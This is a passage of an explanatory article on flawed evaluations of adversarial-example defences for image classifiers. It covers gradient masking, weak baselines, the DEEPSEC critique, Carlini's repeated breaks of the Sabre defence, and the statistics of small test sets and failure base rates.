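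The largest drop was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The original attack therefore had almost no useful gradient, and the paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the gradient computed correctly and 128 random draws per image, robust accuracy was 2.73% if one misclassified draw counted as a failure, and 25.78% under a majority vote.

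*DiffBreak* also shows that an adaptive attack need not be elaborate. Once the gradients were computed correctly, the special attacks that other researchers had invented for diffusion purification did no better overall than the ordinary gradient attack, and sometimes did worse. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

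### Can authors be expected to try every attack?

Authors can reasonably object that they could never finish meeting this standard. Carlini and colleagues write that a paper must show that every attack that might work is ineffective, and they call robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack succeeds, but nobody can test every attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust, so no finite list of attacks is enough. Their team included some of the most experienced attackers in the field, and they had the advantage of examining one finished defence at a time.

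Authors need to try the attacks that follow from their own design, but not every possible attack. For example, authors who build a detector know what it measures and can attack that measurement, and those who add randomness know to average over it. All thirteen breaks used published techniques, so the original authors could have attempted them.

Authors can also explain why they stopped strengthening their attack. Tramèr and colleagues did this for asymmetrical adversarial training, which they had reduced only to 37% and 11%. They thought a much stronger attack was unlikely because the defence and their attack were both simple, and the defence showed no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts also removed only about one more percentage point. A later attack could still prove them wrong, but a reader can examine each reason, which is impossible when a paper only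 lists the attacks that were run.

The objection is strongest for cases like the detector by Roth and colleagues. They considered randomness and modified an attack to handle it, and they missed only the role of confidence, so it would be unfair to call them careless. But for someone deciding whether to rely on the detector, the effort put into the test matters less than whether the test could have found the weakness.

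### Questions for an "adaptive attack" paragraph

Imagine a defence that adds random noise to an image, cleans it with a denoising network, and rejects the result if the classifier's confidence looks abnormal. The (invented) paper says: "We consider an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of our method. We ran PGD, BIM, MIM and AutoAttack and report the strongest, which leaves 61% accuracy. PGD with BPDA leaves 63%." A reader could ask:

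1. Which attack deals with each part of the defence? BPDA deals with the denoiser. Nothing in the paragraph deals with the confidence check.
2. What does the attack maximise, and would a very high value mean that the whole system had failed? PGD's usual loss rewards confidence, which here helps the detector.
3. How does the adapted attack compare with the ones that ignore the defence? It did two points worse, so the adaptation probably doesn't work.
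4. Do the attacks differ in how they search? Three of the four names in the list are nearly the same method.
5. How many random draws did the attack average over at each step, and how many times did the authors classify each finished image? Without both numbers, the 61% could come from single lucky draws.
6. Did AutoAttack print a warning, and which version did the authors run?
7. What did the authors try that failed, and why did they stop? An author who has seriously tried to break a defence usually has something to say about this.

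## What do weak baselines and numbers that cannot be reproduced reveal?

A robust accuracy means little until the reader knows what other defences achieve at the same perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a score of 55% would have beaten every ICML 2019 entry on RobustBench, but would have ranked 60th in April 2026. Authors choose which scores to report beside their own, and a poor choice can make a defence look like an advance even if they tested it with competent attacks.

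### How a comparison flatters a defence

The easiest mistake is to copy a competing defence's score from the paper that first reported it. The k-WTA paper reported 50.0%, but k-WTA is broken, so a score of 52% for a new defence would not be evidence of progress. RobustBench listed a k-WTA network at 18.50% in late 2020 and had lowered the figure to 7.40% by April 2026, after an evaluation that restarted a black-box attack 30 times.

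Leaderboard scores also go out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench and named MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with scores of 75.28% and 62.12%. RobustBench had already lowered both scores, and neither model still ranks first. Bunzel was studying clean accuracy, so the old scores hardly affect his conclusions, but an author who copies them will compare a new defence with outdated numbers.

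A paper can also leave out the strongest competitor. A 2026 paper that compares its 55% only with the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues from 2018 appears to gain 11 points, though the best model on the leaderboard scores almost 19 points higher than the new result. The omission may be fair, because the top models are very large and trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. The best small network of the ResNet-18 type trained without extra or generated images has 52.48%, so 55% would be a good result in that category. The paper needs to state which comparison it is making and why.

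A paper can also make its defence look stronger by testing rival defences with a different attack. The RobustBench documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. In its example, one model tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images has 58.0% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack, but 52.0% under two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. If one paper had used the first attack and another the second, their results for the same model would have differed by six points.

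A baseline can also be badly trained. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) that adversarially trained networks lose robustness if training goes on too long. Stopping early matched the gains of almost all recent improvements on adversarial training. Many of the newer methods had therefore beaten a baseline that could have been improved just by stopping its training earlier.

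Papers often omit the undefended model as a baseline. Without it, readers can't tell whether a defence with 84% clean accuracy lowered the network's accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel estimates that the CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. For the 41 models with an exact match, the estimate is 7.9 points.

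### The DEEPSEC critique

Ling, Ji and colleagues built DEEPSEC, a software platform that re-implements many published attacks and defences, to compare them uniformly. They presented the results at IEEE S&P 2019. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) praised the aim but rejected nearly all of the results.

His main objection is that DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then replayed them on each defended one. The paper called this a white-box test, but an attacker who works this way has no access to the defence, not even to its outputs. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini compares this to inventing a processor that stores the bytes of a number in a new order. Existing malware would not run on it, but only because nobody had rewritten the malware yet.

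The attacks themselves were also weak. Carlini compared four of them with other implementations or earlier results:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's implementation on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels | 76% | 95%, CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

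Correct open-source versions of these attacks already existed in CleverHans, and Ling and colleagues hadn't checked their own versions against them. Carlini is not neutral here, since he contributed to CleverHans. But he reports in the draft that he saved the images from CleverHans and ran DEEPSEC's own network on them, and that it misclassified them at the same rate.

DEEPSEC's most important baseline, PGD adversarial training, had three faults. DEEPSEC mixed clean images into the training data, whereas Mądry and colleagues train only on adversarial examples. It also used a small network, though they say the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of their 83. Carlini says these differences may explain why DEEPSEC found, contrary to earlier results, that a weaker form of adversarial training did better than PGD training. Any defence that DEEPSEC compared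 with this baseline had an easier standard to beat than the published method.

DEEPSEC summarised the results by averaging over attacks. If one attack leaves a defence with 90% accuracy and another leaves it with 10%, the average is 50%, but an attacker will use the second one. The averages also combined different threat models, because the attacks measured distance in different ways. According to Carlini, an overall score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a distance measure at random (max-norm with probability 50%, ℓ2 with 45%, ℓ0 with 5%) and then a random attack of that kind. By this score, DEEPSEC's best defence on CIFAR-10 was one that had already proved weaker than PGD training against real attacks.

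Some of DEEPSEC's comparisons between attacks used different sets of images, which can make a weaker attack look stronger. The attacks LLC and ILLC both push an image towards the class the network considers least likely, LLC in one step and ILLC in many. DEEPSEC tested defences only on the attack images that had fooled the undefended network. LLC had produced 134 of these from 1,000 attempts, and ILLC had produced 1,000. Against PGD training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of about 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, but LLC fooled the defended network with about 52 images, and ILLC with 163.

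The draft describes a similar problem with detectors, which can always catch more attacks by raising more false alarms. DEEPSEC compared detectors with false-alarm rates from 1.5% to 9.0%. Ling and colleagues had also tuned the detectors separately for each attack, which a real defender can't do because the attacker chooses an attack after the defence is set.

Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences they tested were "more or less" effective. According to Carlini, most offer no robustness against the best known attacks. He reviewed the study's code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one serious fault in each. He didn't check the others.

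### The record at the standard budgets

A reader who wants a yardstick can look one up. At the start of April 2026 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71% on RobustBench, from a model published at ICML 2024. An undefended network had 0%. The dates of the entries show how quickly the record rose:

| Published | Best robust accuracy so far | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|
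| 2018 | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Yes |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Yes |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

After the first two years, the record rose by about two points a year, and the later gains came with tens or hundreds of millions of generated images.

For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. In the copy of RobustBench's tables at Ecosyste.ms, which has entries up to September 2024, the best model from 2019 scores 29.22%, the best from 2020 scores 38.14%, and the best from 2022 scores 47.60%. Two large models from 2023 score 59.56% and 59.68%, and the second is the highest score in that copy.

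These records have gaps. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims ImageNet records with giant models that are missing from the table. RobustBench also excludes defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop on each input or have gradients that are mostly zero, because such defences often only obstruct gradient attacks. A randomised defence is therefore ineligible, but its paper can still report how far it is from the record of 73.71%.

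### Large gains from cheap methods

Suppose a paper takes an existing robust network, adds a small component without retraining, and reports five more points of robust accuracy. Other groups needed years and enormous amounts of generated data for a gain of that size. Either those groups all overlooked something simple, or the component interferes with the attack. The second explanation is initially more likely because interfering with an attack is easy, as the rounding example showed.

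MeanSparse is a real case, though its gains were smaller. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, process a network after adversarial training, adding operators that suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. Applied to the top models on RobustBench, the method set new records under AutoAttack. Later evaluations lowered every one of them:

| Test | With MeanSparse, as first listed | With MeanSparse, later figure | Comparable model without it |
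|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, max-norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

The apparent gains of 1.6 to 2.6 points became losses of about half a point. For the two max-norm CIFAR tests, RobustBench attributes the lower figures to a version of PGD combined with BPDA, which works around unhelpful gradients. Flattening small variations in a feature probably affects the gradient much as rounding a pixel does. The models keep nearly all the robustness they had from adversarial training.

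A NeurIPS 2021 defence on the same leaderboard had a bigger apparent gain. It adds a stable neural ODE to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, and the combination had 71.28% under AutoAttack. A later test used adversarial images made by attacking the original network. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced the combination's robust accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original network. Anyone who builds on a published model can run this test with little effort, since the original network is available and its gradients work.

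Some defences that report a large improvement or need little computation hold up, so neither trait is enough reason to dismiss a paper. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (2019) changed the loss used in adversarial training. Its model scores 53.08% on RobustBench, nine points more than the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues, with the same network design and no extra data. "Fast Is Better than Free" (2020) greatly reduced the computation needed for adversarial training, and its model scores 43.21%, less than a point below the 2018 model, on a smaller network.

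An example with invented numbers shows how much a better test can change the odds that a reported gain is real. Suppose one in ten low-compute methods really adds five points, and a weak evaluation shows that gain for every method that works and for half of those that don't. Among 100 papers, each testing one such method, the evaluation would show 10 real gains and 45 false ones, so a reported gain would be real 18% of the time. Adding an adaptive attack that exposes 80% of the false gains would leave 9 of them, and a gain that passed would be real 53% of the time. The reader should want that attack before believing the result, but an 18% chance that a gain is real does not prove it false.

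### Numbers nobody can reproduce

Carlini could find DEEPSEC's faults because Ling and colleagues had released their code. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM attack 16 times, it succeeded 32.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, so it was reproducible, but it was less than half the success rate of a correct FGSM. Rerunning a paper's code can confirm that its results were reported accurately, but someone still has to check what the code does.

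The settings in a paper can also differ from those supplied with its code. According to Carlini's draft, the DEEPSEC paper gave a budget of 0.05 and a step of 0.05 for one attack on CIFAR-10, while the instructions with the code suggested 0.1 and 0.5. A reader can't know which settings produced the published result. Carlini left this complaint out of the published critique, perhaps because the other faults mattered more. Code can also change after publication, as Sabre's did.

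Missing settings are easier to overlook than wrong ones. The draft notes that DEEPSEC's table of settings didn't give the number of steps for any of the gradient attacks. More steps and restarts lowered the accuracy under attack of even Mądry and colleagues' digit network by about four points. If the attack on a defence hasn't converged, they can lower it by tens of points. A reader who sees only "PGD, ε = 8/255" can't tell which kind of defence it is.

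Trained models matter as much as code. Without them, a critic has to retrain the defence, which may take weeks, and if the new copy breaks, the defence's inventors can reply that the critic trained it badly. RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard has 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, but the list of downloadable ones at Ecosyste.ms has only 75. RobustBench's maintainers say they haven't yet added some of the others and that some authors don't want theirs included.

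*"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility"* (Olszewski et al., 2023) examined the code and data behind nearly 750 machine-learning papers published at the leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Many of these conferences had introduced committees that check whether submitted code works, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how often papers made code and data available before and after the committees were introduced. Code that had passed such a check did work more often than code that hadn't. Since authors choose whether to submit their code, the checks may have improved it, or better code may have been more likely to be submitted.

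Missing code is weak evidence that a defence fails, because authors also withhold code for commercial reasons or because it was never tidied up. It mainly makes a failure less likely to be discovered, since researchers who break defences prefer targets they can download. A defence without public code that has gone unbroken for five years may have survived many attacks or none.

### What a small test set can support

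Sometimes the number is correct but rests on too few images. If a defence classifies a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 60%, that gives:

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

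The RobustBench tutorial shows how much accuracy on a small sample can differ from accuracy on the full test set. Its model kept 52.0% accuracy on 50 images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, but 59.53% on the whole test set under all four. Adding attacks can only lower accuracy on the same images, so the 50 images were harder than average. The 7.5-point gap is well within the margin of error for a sample of that size.

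Comparing two defences takes more care, because both numbers are uncertain. On separate samples of 100 images, two scores near 60% would have to differ by almost 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both defences on the same images helps, since only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one defence classifies 60 of 100 images correctly and the other 65, and they disagree on 15, with the second correct on 10 of those and the first on 5. Fifteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the five-point lead is still very weak evidence that the second defence is better.

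Even large test sets don't reliably rank the best models when their scores are close. RobustBench's instructions for testing ImageNet models use 5,000 images. The best two models in its table are 0.12 percentage points apart, a difference of six images.

Variation in an attack's results between runs is another source of error. With the spread Carlini measured for DEEPSEC's FGSM, two success rates from single runs would have to be about 19 points apart to be clearly different. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, and Carlini concluded that many of the differences between attacks in its results would not be statistically significant.

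Papers sometimes report that an attack never succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then 50 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. This probability is still 5% when *q* is 5.8%, so no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of about 6%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper limit. Ruling out a rate above 1% would therefore take about 300 failures in a row.

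The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but 50 small variations of one attack on the same image are far from independent. It also covers only the kind of attack used in the evaluation.

### The same faults in privacy research

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr found much the same faults in research on defences against membership inference. In this attack, someone who has a person's record tries to work out from a trained model whether the record was in its training data, which can be sensitive if, for example, everyone in the data had a certain disease. One established defence is DP-SGD, a training method that provides a mathematical privacy guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise. Because the noise usually reduces accuracy, other researchers have proposed defences without a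 guarantee and argued from experiments that these protect privacy with less loss of accuracy.

Aerni and colleagues re-examined five of these defences and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Those evaluations used weak attacks. They also averaged over all records, which hides the few people whose data the model exposes most, much as DEEPSEC's averages hid the attack that worked.

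The original papers also omitted a comparison with a practical version of DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, using so little noise that its formal guarantee became meaningless. None of the five defences could compete with it under the stronger attacks.

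## What did the Sabre paper show its reviewers, and what did only the code show?

Sabre, the defence that scored over 60% at a budget where no classifier can exceed 11.35%, is a good case for separating the faults a reader can find in a paper from those that only its code reveals. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed cleaning each input before it reaches the classifier, first by filtering it by frequency and then by reconstructing it with a neural network. In their talk at IEEE S&P 2024, Diallo and Patras claimed protection even against an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters.

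In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) starts with warning signs in Sabre's published results and includes the Sabre authors' replies. He then traces the problems to the code and breaks successive versions of the defence.

### What a reader of the paper could see

A plot in the Sabre paper shows accuracy against perturbation size, and in his blog post Carlini reads it as over 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5. A perturbation that large can turn every image plain grey, which limits any classifier to 11.35% accuracy. The attacks behind the plot therefore missed adversarial examples that exist for at least 48% of the test images.

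Carlini's paper gives a different figure for this budget, about 92.66%, and doesn't name the dataset. GPT-4 estimated that figure from a screenshot of a plot, which nobody can read to two decimal places, so "over 60%" is safer. The claim fails with either figure, because both are above the limit.

Diallo and Patras replied that the limit is sound but that an attack need not find it. This is true of gradient attacks, because PGD searches for a higher loss and nothing steers it towards plain grey. But it also means that the plotted accuracy is far above the true robust accuracy. The grey picture is a known attack once somebody has pointed it out, and it requires no computation. Adding it to the plot would have brought Sabre's curve down to 11.35% or less at that point. If the attacks missed that much at ε = 0.5, where success is guaranteed, a reader has little reason to trust them at smaller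 budgets in the same plot, such as 0.3, where nobody knows the true robust accuracy in advance.

The second sign was in a results table, where Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. On recorded speech commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. (Carlini's blog post gives the second figure as 94%.) The attack therefore cut the error rate by about three quarters, from 16.43% to 4.32%.

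The authors explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which raises accuracy. Carlini answered that an "attack" that returns every recording unchanged would then be stronger than the ones in the paper. It would leave accuracy at the clean 83.57%, about 12 points lower than PGD did. Denoising might well improve accuracy on noisy recordings, but it can't explain why accuracy is higher with deliberately harmful noise than with no added noise, since the unaltered recordings are denoised too. Whatever the cause, robust accuracy on this task can't be higher than clean accuracy.

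In some of the results, attacks with many steps also did worse than attacks with one, a standard symptom of gradient masking.

The fourth sign is a baseline that scores far too low, which can make almost any defence look like an advance. Spotting it takes some knowledge of other papers. Diallo and Patras reported that adversarial training, their main point of comparison, kept only about 30% accuracy, but the digit network that Mądry's group published in 2017 kept 89.3% at ε = 0.3.

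They replied that they had trained the baseline with a seven-step attack. Mądry's group also used seven steps for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it used 40 steps of size 0.01. Seven steps of that size move a pixel by at most 0.07 from where it started, which is less than a quarter of a budget of 0.3, so a seven-step attack needs much larger steps to train a network properly. The reply may explain the baseline's low number, but it doesn't make the comparison fair, because readers want to know whether Sabre beats adversarial training as others have managed to do it.

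Finally, the paper contained no attack designed against Sabre. It used the word "adaptive", but explained that this meant the best of several fixed attacks. All the gradient attacks had to pass their gradients through Sabre's cleaning stage, so a fault there would weaken them all, and choosing the strongest wouldn't help. Anyone designing an attack on Sabre would first have had to ask how the gradient gets through that stage, which leads more or less directly to the bug.

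### GPT-4 and a checklist

Besides reading the Sabre paper himself, Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for evaluating defences and had it look for the paper's faults, partly from screenshots. He argues that catching them takes no special expertise. In the blog post he tells readers that after one short lesson they could have done a better job than the programme committee, and he suspects that the reviewers were either unable to do the work or too overloaded.

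The experiment partly supports Carlini, since GPT-4, a general-purpose language model available in 2024, could recognise the faults once someone had told it what to look for. But he tested only one paper, which he already knew was faulty, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4 with the same checklist would wrongly find faults in a sound evaluation. Its output also needs checking, because it gave a figure of 92.66% where a person looking at what is apparently the same plot saw something over 60%.

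The checklist probably mattered a lot. An unsigned "AI review" of the Sabre talk on a conference-summary website calls Sabre a "genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and mentions none of the problems. The two models had different material and instructions, so this comparison is only anecdotal. Still, a summary of a talk tends to repeat the speaker's claims unless someone asks for the numbers to be checked against each other.

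Recognising a bad evaluation is also much easier than breaking the defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for each of a large set of defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the defences in their original research code. The best result on the original code was 21%. The benchmark dates from early 2025, and newer models may do far better, but the gap between the rewritten and original code suggests how much work remains after someone has spotted the warning signs.

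### The fault in the original code

In the code that Diallo and Patras released, a wrapper around Sabre's cleaning stage applied BPDA, the workaround that substitutes an approximate gradient in the backward pass. The cleaning stage already had a good gradient, so the wrapper replaced it with a worse one.

An invented two-pixel example shows how badly that can fail. Suppose a filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average. The loss rises by 3 per unit of brightness in the first filtered pixel and falls by 4 per unit in the second. Brightening either original pixel by one unit brightens both filtered pixels by half a unit, so the true gradient for each original pixel is (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, and the attacker should darken both.

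Suppose the attacker uses the simplest stand-in, which treats the filter as if it changed nothing. The gradients then appear to be +3 and −4, so the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. Their average doesn't change, so the classifier receives the same image as before. PGD can repeat this for a thousand steps without making progress.

Carlini removed the wrapper by editing one line and left the rest of the original attack unchanged. Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

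Editing the defence's own code is a fair way to show that it is broken, because a white-box attacker may compute gradients in any way that works, provided the finished images fool the real defence. The wrapper affects only the backward pass, so the edited program gives every image the same label as the original.

A reader could not have found the wrapper from the paper alone, but could have worked out that something was wrong with the gradients, because that one fault explains both the weak many-step attacks and the missed examples at ε = 0.5. Several of the signs probably came from a single line of code, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The poor baseline is separate, since it concerns how the authors trained another network.

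Finding the line also required working code, which is often unavailable. While assembling their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code. After a few hours on each, they could reproduce 46. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures, and they stress that a failure to run doesn't mean a paper is wrong. But an outsider would find it very hard to spot a bug like Sabre's in any of the other 165.

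### Three more versions

After the first break, Diallo and Patras said that their initial code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. Carlini accepts that this can happen, especially when researchers tidy up code for release. But he objects that the new version added a component that the paper never mentions.

The component rounds the input before the model uses it. The line of code printed in Carlini's blog post shows that the coarseness depends on the budget ε, which the defence takes as a setting. If ε is below 0.08, the component rounds to the nearest tenth. For larger budgets it rounds to the nearest whole number, which turns pixel values between 0 and 1 into pure black or pure white.

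On MNIST, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most of what an attacker can do at ε = 0.3, because the digits are almost entirely black and white. A black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered from 1 to 0.7 goes back to 1. The attacker is left with the greyish pixels along the edges of the strokes. Any robustness gained this way would come from the dataset having so few grey pixels, not from filtering by frequency.

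In the photographs of CIFAR-10, rounding can enlarge an attacker's change. At the usual budget of 0.031, Sabre rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.42 normally becomes 0.4, but an attacker can raise it to 0.451, which becomes 0.5. For pixels like this one, the rounding turns a change of 0.031 into one of 0.1, while also hiding the gradient from the attacker.

The first version had a wrapper that shouldn't have been there, and the second was missing one around the rounding step. The attack therefore tried to follow the gradient through the rounding, which gives almost no useful direction. Carlini added a BPDA wrapper there, again by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline.

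Setting ε to 0 also turns off the rounding. If somebody measured clean accuracy with ε at 0 and accuracy under attack with ε above 0, the two numbers would describe different classifiers, and the second could well be higher. This might have something to do with the odd result on speech commands, though that is a guess. In use, a defence has to treat all inputs the same way, because it can't know which ones an attacker has altered.

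Carlini sent this second attack to the authors, who said their fix was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He then emailed them six times in six weeks, asking for the code, a description of the change, or the place in the paper that described it, but got none of these. He also contacted the conference's programme chairs, and several exchanges with them produced nothing new. Carlini posted the first version of his paper on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference, where Diallo presented Sabre.

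The third version of the code came out in late May, after the conference. It changed about 300 lines, and the paper described none of the changes. Carlini switched off one line while generating the adversarial examples, and accuracy fell to 0% again. He wrote on his blog that there was "nothing new to learn from this third break". He later broke a fourth version too.

### Could the missing component have been a detail?

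The authors said they left the additional component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to their method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replies that if the component isn't needed, then Sabre is the defence described in the paper, which he has reduced to 0%. If it is needed to stop his attack, he argues, then the paper left out an essential part.

The original paper runs to 19 pages in the proceedings, so it had room for the one sentence needed to mention the rounding. Conference papers do often leave out preprocessing steps to save space, and Diallo and Patras may honestly have thought of the rounding as one of those.

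The original experiments may also have used the rounding, with only the first code release lacking it. In that case, the authors would not have invented a new defence after the fact. Their published accuracies would still be unreliable, because they would have come from attacks that couldn't get a useful gradient through the rounding. Under either account, the attacks failed because of how the authors had computed the gradient.

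Repairing a broken defence is legitimate, but the repaired version is a new defence and needs its own description and tests. The results in the Sabre paper don't apply to code written after publication, and critics can't refute a fix that no one will show them.

### Which signs needed only the paper?

| Sign or fault | Was the paper enough? | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Yes | The grey-picture limit |
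| Higher accuracy under attack than without it | Yes | The two numbers in the same table |
| Many-step attacks weaker than one-step attacks | Yes | The knowledge that more steps should help |
| Adversarial training at about 30% | Yes, with one other paper | The published figure of about 90% |
| No attack designed against Sabre | Yes | The list of attacks and what each one targets |
| Wrapper that spoiled the gradient | No | The original code |
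| Rounding step that the paper never mentions | No | The second version of the code |
| Rounding step without the wrapper it needed | No | The second version of the code |
| About 300 further lines of undocumented changes | No | The third version of the code |

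## How well do the signs predict that a defence will be broken?

The Sabre paper contained several warning signs, and Carlini then broke the defence by editing one line of code. This is weak evidence that the signs predict failure, because skilled attackers break most of the defences they go after, whether or not the paper shows a sign. A sign helps a reader only if it appears more often in papers whose defence fails than in papers whose defence holds. To judge that, a reader needs to know what share of defences fail and how often papers with sound defences show the same signs.

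### How often attackers succeed

In the paper on their benchmark AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues name four studies that each broke a batch of published defences. Earlier sections described three of them. The fourth, by Croce and colleagues in 2022, tested defences that adapt the input or the network during classification.

| Year | Study | Examined | Broken | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
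| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | Detectors from seven papers |
| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 7, one of them partly | All ICLR 2018 papers claiming white-box robustness without a proof |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | Accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, one for each distinct idea |
| 2022 | Croce and colleagues | 9 | 9 | Defences that adapt at test time |

That makes 39 of 41, or 95%. The tally depends a little on what counts as a break, and Carlini and colleagues put the 2018 figure at eight. Later papers often cite these rounds as a pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for instance, lists the first three as a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break.

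Forty-one defences are a small part of the literature, though. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 defences from top venues that adaptive attacks have bypassed. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 preprints from ten years and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. Fifty is about 3% of those, or 6% if half of the 1,652 are false positives, which their filter deliberately let in. No attack paper of this kind shows whether the remaining defences can be broken.

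### Who gets attacked

Attackers don't choose their targets at random. Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it looked obviously insecure, and others pick defences with a new idea or a striking claim. Attackers also have a good reason to prefer defences with working code. According to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, the team that tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had code that was public or available on request.

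Most failed attempts to break a defence go unpublished. They are hard to publish because the failure might only mean that the team wasn't good enough. Tramèr and colleagues complain that even papers about successful attacks typically show only the final attack and leave out what didn't work. Their own study avoids part of this problem, since they published the result for every defence they had initially selected.

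But they had selected one defence per idea, which can greatly distort the base rate. Dozens of published defences differ only in how they run adversarial training, the approach that has held up best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers include 40 such variants, which all hold, and 60 papers that each try a different idea, of which 55 fail. The failure rate among papers is 55%. A study that takes one paper per idea examines 61 defences and finds 55 failures, or about 90%.

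There is also a bias in the other direction, because some breaks may go unpublished. Carlini and colleagues note that academics don't usually regard breaking one defence as a research contribution. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, argues that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting published errors. Someone who breaks a single defence in an afternoon may therefore never write it up, so a defence without a published break may already have failed.

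The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample, because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. Seven of the nine defences failed (78%). If the nine papers are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 97%.

### What one sign adds

The following numbers are also invented. Out of 1,000 proposed defences, 900 fail and 100 are sound. A certain sign appears in 80% of the papers whose defence fails and in 30% of the others. The sign therefore appears in 720 + 30 = 750 papers, and 720 of those 750 defences (96%) fail. Of the 250 papers without the sign, 180 (72%) still describe a defence that fails.

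The same calculation is shorter with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{holds}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{fails})}{P(\text{holds})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{fails})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{holds})}$$

The odds of failure start at 9 to 1. If the sign is present, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the odds rise to 24 to 1. If the sign is absent, the ratio is 0.2/0.7 and the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1.

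A clean paper is therefore weak reassurance, and most of the reason is the base rate. If fewer defences fail, the same sign tells a reader much more:

| Share of defences that fail | Chance of failure if the sign appears | Chance of failure if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 75% | 89% | 46% |
| 90% | 96% | 72% |

The uncertainty about the base rate affects how useful the sign is for choosing a defence. If 50% of defences are broken, somebody could reasonably prefer papers without the sign and expect most of their defences to hold. But nearly three quarters of those defences would still be broken if the base rate were 90%.

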